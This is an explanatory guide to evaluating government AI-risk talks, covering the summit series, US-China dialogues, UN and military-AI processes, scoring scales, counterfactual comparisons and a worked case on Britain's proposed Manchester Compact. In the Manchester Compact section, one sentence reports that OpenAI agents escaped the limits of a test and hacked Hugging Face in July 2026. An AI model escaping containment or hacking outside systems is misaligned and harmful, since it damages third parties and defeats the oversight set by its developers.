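# How to tell whether government talks on AI risk produce results

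## What government AI risk talks are

Government talks on AI risk are meetings in which officials from several countries discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence and what they could do together about them. These dangers include AI making it easier to carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, clashes between armed forces that misread each other's AI systems, and people losing control of very capable AI. Such talks have become frequent since 2023. Most fall into four groups: a series of global summits, direct talks between two governments, processes at the United Nations (UN), and conferences on military AI.

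### The four kinds of talks

The best-known government talks on AI risk are the AI summits. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in 2023, South Korea and Britain ran the second from Seoul, and France and India hosted later ones. Heads of government or ministers attend alongside technology executives, researchers and civil society groups, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The summits are not based on a treaty. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) calls them an "improvised sequence of summits" that relies heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and secure commitments.

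A summit normally ends with a communiqué, a joint text whose wording every signatory has accepted. The AI summits call theirs declarations, and they have no legal force. Leaders of 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. Governments can attend without signing. China signed at Bletchley and attended the Seoul summit but did not sign the Seoul Declaration, according to Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation*. Companies make their own promises alongside the declarations, and these are also voluntary. Other governments can still quote a declaration back to a leader who signed it.

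Bilateral official talks are much smaller. R. David Edelman, who once worked on technology policy in the US government, said in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that when diplomats call a meeting "intergovernmental", they generally mean that companies and civil society have no seat. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reported that the United States and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Their presidents took up the subject again in 2026. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry said that one round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, which are run by officials who mainly deal with tariffs.

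The people in a bilateral meeting can commit their own governments, and a president can do it on the spot, but the written record is weak. Each side usually publishes a readout, its own account of the meeting, which the other side has not approved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), on the presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, is typical and consists almost entirely of Xi's remarks. Two readouts of the same meeting can differ on what the leaders agreed. After the presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, the White House announced that they had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. The White House fact sheet also mentioned rare earths,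 which China's main readout did not name, according to Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*.

Almost every state can take part in AI talks at the UN. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the founding resolution for the UN's AI work, created a scientific panel and a yearly meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Members adopted it without a vote, according to the Assembly's record. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, which summarises the research without telling governments what to do. The Dialogue lasts up to two days, and the Assembly described it as "a platform to discuss" cooperation. The panel and the Dialogue deal only with civilian AI. Resolutions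 of this sort can set up UN bodies, but they do not bind member states.

The first Dialogue, in Geneva, drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a notice from the civil society project CADE. The paper it produced is a summary by the two co-chairs, so no government had to accept the wording. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs observed, including that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. The second Dialogue has a slightly harder task, because the Assembly has instructed its co-chairs to hold consultations in which governments are to agree on "common understandings" about priorities.

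Military AI has its own conferences, the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each ends with a paper that states may endorse: a Call to Action from The Hague, a Blueprint for Action from Seoul, and Pathways to Action from A Coruña in Spain. According to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by two researchers at RSIS, a Singapore institute, 85 states attended the third summit, and the paper from that summit is not legally binding. China and the United States endorsed the first paper, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third. The Netherlands and South Korea have also sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI to bring some of the same ideas to more states.

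The number of signatories to these papers depends on the date of the count, because states go on signing after a meeting closes. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, gave 35 endorsements at A Coruña as the summit ended. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* has since reached 45. The count for India's summit also rose. The state broadcaster News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported endorsements from 88 countries and international organisations the day after the close, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* put the number above 90.

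| Date | Event | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First REAIM summit, The Hague | Military | RSIS |
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Summit series | CSIS |
| 14 May 2024 | First US-China AI dialogue, Geneva | Bilateral | Xu and Sun |
| 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Summit series | CSIS |
| 2024 | Second REAIM summit, Seoul | Military | RSIS |
| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | Summit series | Brookings |
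| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly creates the panel and the Dialogue | UN | UN General Assembly |
| 4–5 February 2026 | Third REAIM summit, A Coruña | Military | RSIS |
| 18–19 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Summit series | CADE |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | Bilateral | Arms Control Association |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First Global Dialogue, Geneva | UN | CADE |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Bilateral | Xinhua |

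The second UN Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

### Tracks, norms and confidence-building measures

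Every entry in the table is a track-one talk, meaning that officials attend with authority to speak for their governments, even where companies and researchers also take part. Track-two talks are between experts, many of them former officials, who have no such authority. The two can run at the same time. At about the time the American and Chinese envoys met in Geneva in 2024, experts from both countries were holding an unofficial meeting in Thailand, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 track-two dialogues on AI between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

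Edelman, who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, argues that it is valuable because governments do not have to take responsibility for the ideas raised there. Experts can try out an idea while both governments keep "total deniability", and officials can then take it up or drop it. However, a track-two paper commits no state, whatever its title. In October 2025 former officials, academics and industry experts from the two countries met in Beijing and issued a text, published as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). A reader who saw only the last two words of the title could mistake it for a deal between governments. Some meetings, called track 1.5, mix the two forms. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one in Beijing in August 2026, where Chinese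 agencies and think tanks met with American participants.

Officials in these talks also try to agree on norms and confidence-building measures. A norm is a shared standard of how states should behave, and it is usually non-binding. A confidence-building measure is a practical step meant to stop rivals from misreading each other, such as giving notice of a military exercise or naming a contact point. These measures often look easier to agree on than norms because rivals can take such steps while disagreeing about nearly everything else. The A Coruña paper has elements of both. Its endorsers affirmed human responsibility over AI-powered weapons, which is a norm. They also encouraged one another to share information on how they oversee military AI, which works as a confidence-building measure, but only "where consistent with national security".

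### Output, outcome and impact

People who evaluate aid projects have long distinguished between what a project delivers and what it changes. INTRAC's *Outputs, outcomes and impact* (2023), a guide from a British charity that trains such evaluators, gives the example of a project that hands out seeds and trains farmers to plant them. The seeds and training are outputs. The outcomes are that the farmers plant the seeds, harvest the crops, and eat or sell them. If the families live better in the long run, that is the impact. If the seeds are handed out but never planted, the project has delivered an output without producing an outcome or impact.

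The output of talks is what they directly produce, such as a declaration, a contact line or a panel. The outcome is how states then behave, and the impact is how the danger changes. According to the OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), outputs are within the control of the team that does the work, so organisers are likely to announce them first. Outcomes depend on what ministries, armies and companies do after the talks end.

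INTRAC's guide warns that whether a result is an output or an outcome depends on the viewpoint. A well-performed eye operation is an output for a charity that operates on patients but an outcome for one that trains surgeons. AI talks have the same problem. If a summit leads to a new AI safety institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models), the institute can count as an output of the summit, while the institute's own outputs are its tests. It helps to classify results consistently from the viewpoint of the talks, by asking what followed from them.

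Diplomats call the closing paper of a conference its "outcome document", though an evaluator would call it an output. They may also call the meeting itself an outcome. On 15 June 2026, three weeks before the Global Dialogue began, the United Nations (2026) described it as "a concrete outcome" of an earlier UN agreement.

### Who claims success, and what they claim

Hosts have obvious reasons to call a meeting a success. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the Bletchley Declaration a "landmark achievement". India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, hailed the New Delhi summit for its "grand success", as OdishaBytes reported. That summit also brought investment, and *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) paired the declaration with a $200 billion boost in its headline. The investment has no obvious bearing on AI risk, though it may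 be very welcome to India. Hosts can also be credited with benefits before a summit takes place. When Switzerland was chosen to host the 2027 summit, digitalswitzerland's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* presented the decision as already strengthening the country's position in the global dialogue on AI.

The ministries that negotiate also benefit, because a successful round justifies the next one. Companies get publicity. In Seoul, selected industry representatives presented their safety measures to heads of government and took on no new legal duty. Experts close to the process share some of this interest. Velasco and colleagues, who judged the early summits successful, drew on a workshop with representatives of the summits' organisers, and two of the many co-authors work at Google DeepMind, whose models the summits discuss. Their judgment may still be right, and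 insiders often know things that outsiders cannot. But since most of the summit documents are voluntary, no court or inspector will rule on whether anyone kept to them, and the first description of a meeting tends to last.

The results that governments and organisers claim fall into seven kinds:

- A threat list: governments name the same dangers in a shared text, as they did at Bletchley Park.
- A definition: governments adopt a common term, as when the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to speak of "super intelligence", in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).
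- A hotline: two governments open a line for urgent warnings, such as the AI safety channel that CBS News reported from the same meeting.
- A pledge: states or companies promise to do something, as 16 technology companies did in Seoul when they undertook to publish safety frameworks.
- A changed doctrine: a state alters its official position on how its forces will use AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, implied something close to this when he said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).
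- A new institution: a body exists that did not exist before, such as a national AI safety institute or the UN's scientific panel.
- The relationship itself: the two sides are talking, and a discussion series at Fudan University in Shanghai raised the possibility that open channels are in themselves a way of managing risk.

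## Setting the test before judging the talks

Hosts and ministries usually choose the standard by which people judge their talks, and they often choose it after the meeting. Anyone who wants an independent judgment has to write a test down first. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write down what the talks are for.
2. Record the starting point, meaning what each government already says and does.
3. Name the evidence that would count, and the date by which it should appear.
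4. When results come in, place each one on a scale from 0 to 4.
5. Estimate what would have happened without the talks.

Someone judging a past summit can still follow these steps but should take the purpose and the starting point from documents written before the meeting.

### Purpose, starting point and evidence

The stated purpose of talks should describe a change in what governments or companies do. "Agree a declaration on AI safety" is a poor purpose, because signing the declaration achieves it. "Each government tells the other about serious AI incidents within a week" is better, because two governments could sign a text promising this and still fail to do it.

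The organisers' own goals are the obvious starting point for a test, but adopting them unchanged is risky. Helm and Sprinz pointed out in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, a 2000 study of European agreements on acid rain, that negotiators often word broad goals vaguely so that every state can accept them. The UN climate convention, for example, aims to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate, and it is hard to tell when a state has failed to do that. Specific targets are easier to check, but they are negotiated by the states that must meet them, so success may only mean that the targets were easy.

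Helm and Sprinz chose to measure how much pollution each country emitted, which falls between a treaty's rules and the state of the environment. Rules are easy to find, but states may ignore them. The state of the environment matters most, but data are often missing and damage can take a long time to heal. For AI talks, the equivalents would be incident reports sent, models tested before release, or releases delayed.

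The starting point is whatever laws, promises and habits exist before the talks. Recording it makes it harder for governments to present old policies as new results. If a ministry funds an AI testing programme in March and a summit declaration welcomes it in October, the programme is part of the starting point.

The evidence should be observable by outsiders. It also needs a deadline, because otherwise supporters can always say the results are on their way.

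People rarely publish such criteria in advance, but researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, did so a month before the Paris summit. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, lists three criteria: the summit series has a secure future, the United States and China take part at senior level, and participants report progress on earlier safety promises and set new targets. The first two concern whether meetings continue and who comes to them. The series has survived, since India hosted the next summit and Switzerland will host another, but that doesn't show whether any company or government has become more careful. Dennis and colleagues valued survival because they saw the series as the only AI forum outside the UN where China considers itself a founding member. Survival may therefore be necessary for later results, but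 it is not itself a result. The criterion about earlier promises is much closer to a real test. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, so an observer knew what to look for and when.

### The scale from 0 to 4

The scale was created for this reference, and no official body uses it. The examples in the table are invented and involve a hotline that two governments use to warn each other about AI incidents.

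| Level | What exists | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A meeting | Officials discuss warning each other about AI incidents |
| 1 | An agreed text | Both governments accept a sentence in favour of a warning line |
| 2 | An arrangement with an owner, a procedure and a date | Each side names an office, they settle what to report, and the line opens on a set day |
| 3 | The arrangement used, or the pledge carried out | One office warns the other about a real incident |
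| 4 | A costly change of conduct that would not have happened without the talks | A government makes a company withdraw a profitable model after a warning that it would not otherwise have received |

The scale applies to individual results, so one summit can produce a declaration at level 1 and a testing arrangement at level 3. A text counts as agreed only if every government concerned has accepted the wording. A promise that appears in only one government's readout stays at level 0 until the other side confirms it. Level 2 requires all three parts because an arrangement with no owner tends to lapse when the officials who negotiated it move on, and one with no date can stay in preparation for years.

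For level 3, a judge only has to check that something happened. Level 4 also requires a sacrifice, such as lost sales or a secret shared with a rival, because governments often do easy things for the publicity. And it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the talks, so a judge can't award it before doing the fifth step.

Levels 0 to 2 are outputs, and levels 3 and 4 are outcomes. The scale has no level for impact, because the danger from AI also depends on how fast the technology advances and could grow even if talks work well.

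The numbers only give an order, so it makes no sense to add or average them. Ten declarations don't add up to one working arrangement. The scale also ignores how much changed, so anyone judging the talks has to assess that too. For example, a warning line that two governments use once, for a trivial fault, reaches level 3 and ranks above an ambitious testing scheme that has yet to start.

### The no-talks comparison

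The effect of talks should be judged by comparing what happened with what would have happened without them, which can only be estimated. Comparing conduct before and after the talks is simpler but can mislead badly. Helm and Sprinz rejected that method for acid rain because countries might have cut pollution anyway, as technology improved or, in Eastern Europe, as economies collapsed. The same doubt applies to the fall in recorded intrusions after the United States and China made a cyber agreement in 2015.

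Helm and Sprinz turned the comparison into a score. For something that people want less of, it is:

score = (no-talks value − actual value) ÷ (no-talks value − best achievable value)

Suppose two governments hold talks to get companies to report more of their serious AI incidents. Without the talks, 40 serious incidents a year would go unreported. With them, 30 do, and with perfect cooperation none would. The score is (40 − 30) ÷ (40 − 0), or 0.25, so the talks achieved a quarter of what was possible. A score of 0 would mean the talks made no difference, and 1 that they achieved everything perfect cooperation could have. Helm and Sprinz subtract in the opposite order because they measure cuts in pollution, where more is better, but the result is the same.

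Now suppose that 25 incidents went unreported in the year before the talks, when companies ran fewer AI systems. A before-and-after comparison would show a rise from 25 to 30, and the talks would look like a failure even though they kept the number from reaching 40.

The score depends heavily on values that nobody can observe. If the no-talks value was 32, the score falls to about 0.06, and if it was 50, it rises to 0.4. If 20 incidents a year would escape notice under any arrangement, the best achievable value is 20 and the original case scores 0.5. Even the actual value is hard to measure here, since unreported incidents become known only through leaks, audits or late admissions.

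Helm and Sprinz tried the method on two agreements. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required states to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% between 1980 and 1993. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required them to keep nitrogen oxide emissions in 1994 no higher than in 1987. To estimate what would have happened without the sulphur agreement, research teams in ten countries interviewed senior experts from government, environmental groups and universities. A specialist on the whole agreement answered the same questions, and the researchers averaged the answers where they differed. For nitrogen oxides they had only the specialist's estimates, and they advised more caution about those results.

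The best achievable value comes from a model. Without an agreement, each country in the model counts only the damage that pollution does on its own territory. Under perfect cooperation, all countries together minimise the total cost of pollution and of reducing it. The best achievable value depends on how damage grows as pollution increases, so it was calculated under two assumptions about that growth.

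| Pollutant | Assumption about damage | Cut without the agreement | Actual cut | Best achievable cut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Each extra tonne does more harm than the last | 41% | 49% | 62% | 0.39 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Each extra tonne does equal harm | 41% | 49% | 76% | 0.24 |
| Nitrogen oxides | Each extra tonne does more harm than the last | 11% | 14% | 21% | 0.31 |
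| Nitrogen oxides | Each extra tonne does equal harm | 11% | 14% | 45% | 0.11 |

Because the percentages are rounded, scores calculated from them differ slightly from the published ones. Helm and Sprinz thought the higher scores were more realistic. Under either assumption, the agreements did some good but fell far short of what was possible.

### Can anyone estimate the missing values?

Scholars have argued for years about whether such estimates are worth making. In 1992 Arild Underdal, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, proposed comparing actual conduct with what would have happened without an agreement, to show whether the agreement mattered, and with the best possible result, to show whether it solved the problem. Helm and Sprinz later combined both comparisons into one number, and the approach became known as the Oslo-Potsdam solution.

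The main critic of the Oslo-Potsdam method for measuring how well agreements work was Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental agreements. Young (2001), in *Inferences and Indices*, judged the results of such efforts modest, "though hardly trivial". Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal, in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, set out the objections and answered them. One objection is that the method assumes there would be no cooperation without an agreement, which makes the agreement look more effective than it is. Another is that the method ignores economic, technological and population changes. Young also thought the idea of a "best achievable" result was contested, and worried that an agreement with harmful side effects could score well.

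Hovi and colleagues replied that the experts who supplied the estimates knew how much states were already cooperating, so the figures did not assume the worst case. They accepted that the model leaves things out and that people can define the best result in several ways, but said that every model in political science leaves things out and that Young had not offered a better one. Most usefully, they argued that the direction of a change is easier to predict than its exact size. A comparison between two estimates can still be right if both contain the same error.

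The rejoinder *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution* (2003) says that Young still saw the method as fundamentally flawed. It defends the method as imperfect but a serious candidate among the tools available, and accepts other procedures as legitimate and useful. The two sides may be closer than this suggests. In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young later compared the findings of two large research projects and concluded that regimes, meaning the rules and institutions that states build around a problem, do make a difference. In a 2011 review, Young described his outlook as "cautious optimism".

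Young's objections are stronger for AI talks than they were for acid rain. Europe had decades of emissions data and models of the cost of cutting pollution. Nobody has anything similar for the loss of control over AI, and the technology can change the situation completely within months. The best achievable value is the weaker of the two estimates, because experts disagree on what perfect cooperation would look like. Some would stop training the most powerful models, while others would be content with common testing standards.

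A range is therefore better than a single score. In the incident example, the no-talks value might lie between 32 and 50. The talks would have helped at either end of that range, so a judge can say that they helped but should not put much weight on the score of 0.25. If the range ran from 25 to 50, the judge could not say whether the talks helped.

Hovi and colleagues list several ways to estimate what would have happened without the talks, including expert panels, computer simulation, statistics, and tracing how the talks could have changed the earlier situation. Expert panels are probably the most practical for AI, if the experts come from different camps and give their estimates separately. Looking at similar countries that stayed out of the talks also helps. Evaluators can also compare several agreements instead of giving each an absolute score, asking, as Mitchell puts it, "so, which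 worked better?"

### Promises that cost nothing to keep

The sulphur figures also show why a record of kept promises can mislead. The Helsinki Protocol required a 30% cut. The experts' estimates imply that emissions across the region as a whole would have fallen by 41% without it, which is more than the target.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, had made this argument about treaties in general. Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. Downs and his co-authors did not dispute the record, but argued that states choose which treaties to make and seldom spend years negotiating promises they expect to break. They compared the other scholars' reasoning to that of a school official who finds that orchestras with 75% fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others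 and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music.

The measure that matters is "depth of cooperation", or how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure, several famous agreements look shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement to limit strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at its existing level, and its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. States made most of their cuts in the gases that damage the ozone layer before they ratified the Montreal Protocol.

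Deeper promises are harder to keep because they give each side more reason to cheat. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to make both countries keep to a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot hold them to a cut of more than about 37%. Declarations on AI carry no penalty for breaking them, so by this reasoning governments will either promise little or break what they promise. A broken promise can also be a sign of ambition. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever, and the one with the most violations.

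The argument has limits. The treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without formal penalties, including a 40% cut in strategic warheads. Downs and colleagues admitted that there was "no easy answer" to these cases. They suspected that the cuts owed much to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which again raises the question of what would have happened without the treaties. A shallow promise can also become deep later. For example, a promise to continue an existing testing programme requires no change until a new government wants to close the programme. It is therefore best to make the no-talks comparison for the date the evidence is due as well as the date of signing.

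To estimate a treaty's depth quickly, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation when it was signed or the earlier trend extended forward as a baseline. This is crude, but better than the percentage of pledges kept, which leaves out how difficult the pledges were.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Most evidence about talks is ambiguous. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone's opinion. A judge starts with a prior, the probability that the talks have changed a government's conduct, and then asks how likely the evidence would be if they had and if they had not:

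new probability = (prior × likelihood if they had) ÷ [(prior × likelihood if they had) + ((1 − prior) × likelihood if they had not)]

Suppose the prior probability that the talks worked is 0.3, and one government then takes a step with real drawbacks for itself, such as ordering its companies to report AI incidents to a rival state. The judge thinks this step had a 0.6 chance of happening if the talks had worked and a 0.2 chance if they had not, since the government might have wanted the rule for its own reasons. The new probability that the talks worked is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.14), or about 0.56.

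Now suppose the governments only issue a warm communiqué. The chance of that is 0.9 if the talks worked and 0.85 if they failed, because diplomats write warm communiqués after almost every meeting. The judge's probability that the talks worked therefore rises only from 0.3 to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.595), or about 0.31. A second communiqué would raise it by even less than the same calculation would give, because officials often copy the wording of the last text.

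If the test sets a deadline, the lack of a costly act by then is also evidence. The likelihood of seeing none is 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.8 if it is false, so the probability of the hypothesis drops from 0.3 to about 0.18.

These likelihoods are guesses, and so is the prior. A sceptic who started at 0.1 would reach only 0.25 after the costly act, while an optimist who started at 0.5 would reach 0.75. Both estimates would rise a lot, though the two would still disagree. Writing the likelihoods down before the talks helps, because someone who has recorded that a warm communiqué is almost certain is less likely to read much into one later.

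### Secret results, early verdicts and rewritten goals

Some talks produce results that governments hide. To end the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Kennedy administration privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, and it concealed the promise for years. An observer in 1963 could see the missiles leave but not know why. AI talks may also produce hidden results, especially where they touch on military systems or intelligence.

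Secrecy makes public silence weaker evidence of failure. If half of all costly acts stayed secret, whether or not the talks had caused them, seeing none by the due date would still lower the probability in the example from 0.3, but only to 0.25 instead of 0.18. An official's assurance that the real successes are secret is very weak evidence, because officials have reason to give it whether or not it is true. Anyone judging the talks should write "unknown" where a result could plausibly be secret, look for visible traces such as a new office or an unexplained change in the rules, and return to the question when officials leave government or archives open.

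Time lags can also cause mistakes. The Helsinki Protocol gave states eight years to meet its target, and anyone who judged it after one year would have found little. Many AI arrangements are less than eight years old, but AI changes so quickly that a verdict after eight years would be useless. It is better to set an early date by which an arrangement should exist and a later one by which somebody should have used it. If nobody is responsible for the arrangement by the early date, there is no need to wait for the later one.

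Organisers can also change the goal once they know the result. Supporters of a summit on AI risk may praise the investment it attracted, as some did after New Delhi. A fair judge can record the investment separately from progress on risk. The simplest protection is to keep a dated copy of the original aims. Governments sometimes have good reasons to change their aims before or during talks, and the copy should then show when and why.

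### The Manchester Compact before the talks begin

Britain's plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI is a good case for the first three steps, because the talks have hardly started. Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the members to agree on the Compact.

Descriptions of the plan's purpose already differ. On 22 September 2026 Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that Burnham wanted to broker a global agreement. A day later Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, used the stronger word "rulebook". By 4 December the first task was consensus on technical standards, according to ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. Journalists chose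 much of this wording, so it does not show that Britain has lowered its aims, but anyone defending the Compact later will have several goals to choose from.

The government's own text is the safest reference. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), dated 30 November, Burnham called for agreement on four "guardrails":

- People can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong, and step in.
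- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The stated aim is to agree the Compact, and an agreed text alone would be level 1. A more demanding aim would be for AI developers in G20 countries to report serious incidents to governments and let independent experts check their work. It should name the United States and China, since the plan needs the support of both (Krasodomski, 2026, *How the UK should push for safer AI*).

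G20 members already have an agreement on AI, *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which they adopted in North Carolina on 2 September. Its accompanying objectives are voluntary (G20, 2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that China and Russia both backed this American plan for light regulation. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports that members preferred existing regulators to new AI watchdogs but still differed over oversight and safety. A Manchester text that only encouraged voluntary information-sharing would therefore add little, while a firm commitment to independent checks would be a real change.

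Human control is not a new idea at the G20 either. Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had already asked the group for a global compact with "effective human oversight", according to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*. *The G20's quiet rebuttal to the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2025) found a consistently cooperative approach to AI in nine years of the group's documents. Another statement of shared principles would continue that record.

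The starting point should also count Britain's own measures, none of which depends on the Compact. They include the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, and £500 million of new money for AI testing and cyber defence. The government had also committed to a bill requiring operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours.

It is less clear what rules Britain has for reporting incidents that AI systems themselves cause. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee sent the government a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking what reporting requirements covered such cases and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The government's answer would be the baseline for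 the guardrail on incident reports.

According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the British plan is for the AI Security Institute to publish details of proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and for leaders to hold a summit in November 2027. A further year after the summit would give governments time to put whatever they agree into practice.

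| Date | Evidence | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Miami meeting | The AI Security Institute publishes proposed standards | None yet, since this is Britain's own paper |
| November 2027 | All G20 members, including the United States and China, accept a text containing the guardrails | 1 |
| November 2027 | The members also settle who receives incident reports, how quickly developers must send them, and when the system starts | 2 |
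| November 2028 | Developers in both the United States and China have sent reports or admitted independent experts under the Compact | 3 |
| November 2028 | A developer has delayed or changed a release because of a check that it would not otherwise have faced | 4 |

The table has no test for the public's confidence that AI is a force for good. Confidence can rise while the danger grows, and the British text gives no measure of confidence. If the government wants credit for that guardrail, it should name a measure before the summit.

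The dates may also be too late. Burnham quoted a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) sent him on 29 November, which warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit to act, according to The Straits Times. An extra check in mid-2027 would show whether any government or company had begun to follow the guardrails early.

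The no-talks comparison should also include Britain's domestic law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although it faces pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. Without the Compact, Britain might have passed such a law sooner. If the talks delay the law and the Compact turns out weak, Britain could have less oversight of AI than it would have had without the talks.

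## Judging threat lists and definitions

Many government meetings on AI end with a shared list of dangers or a shared term. Either one is at most level 1 until somebody acts on it, but some level 1 texts are far more useful than others. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Does the text name specific dangers? A laboratory can test whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon. It cannot test for "risks to society".
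2. Do all sides publish the same words? If the list appears only in separate readouts, each government may be describing a different list.
3. Does the text exclude anything that a party wanted included? A government that accepts an exclusion has given something up, which is a sign of real bargaining. A list with room for every participant's favourite worry costs nobody anything.
4. Does the wording reappear in later law, testing or budgets? Officials who take a danger seriously will sooner or later write rules or spend money because of it.

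Outsiders can rarely answer the question about exclusions with confidence, because governments seldom publish their drafts.

A judge should also check whether two governments would apply a definition to the same cases. The judge could describe ten invented incidents and ask officials from each side which ones count. If their answers differ, the governments have agreed on a word but not on its meaning. "Super intelligence", the term that Trump and Xi agreed to use according to the White House, still has to pass this check. Cyber negotiators have argued for years over the rival terms "cybersecurity" and "information security", which sound like names for one subject.

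*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, has a definition of "frontier" AI that would probably fail. It covers highly capable models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". If "today" means November 2023, the definition now includes many models that anyone can download. If it means the current date, only the newest few qualify, and a dangerous model drops out as soon as a better one appears. The text gives no test score or measure of computing power for deciding which models qualify.

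### How the four summits described the danger

The Bletchley Declaration names "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" as dangers, singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology, and describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". All 28 countries and the EU accepted the same wording, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024.

For Britain this was a large change from a few years earlier. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had concluded that the real risks of AI were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". As late as 2022 the government was asking regulators not to focus on "hypothetical" risks, according to Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) in *From Turing to Tomorrow*. Concern in Britain grew after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the government called the summit partly in response, so the change of mind came before the talks. The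 declaration may have mattered more as a record of other countries' views, since Ritchie and colleagues call it the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed.

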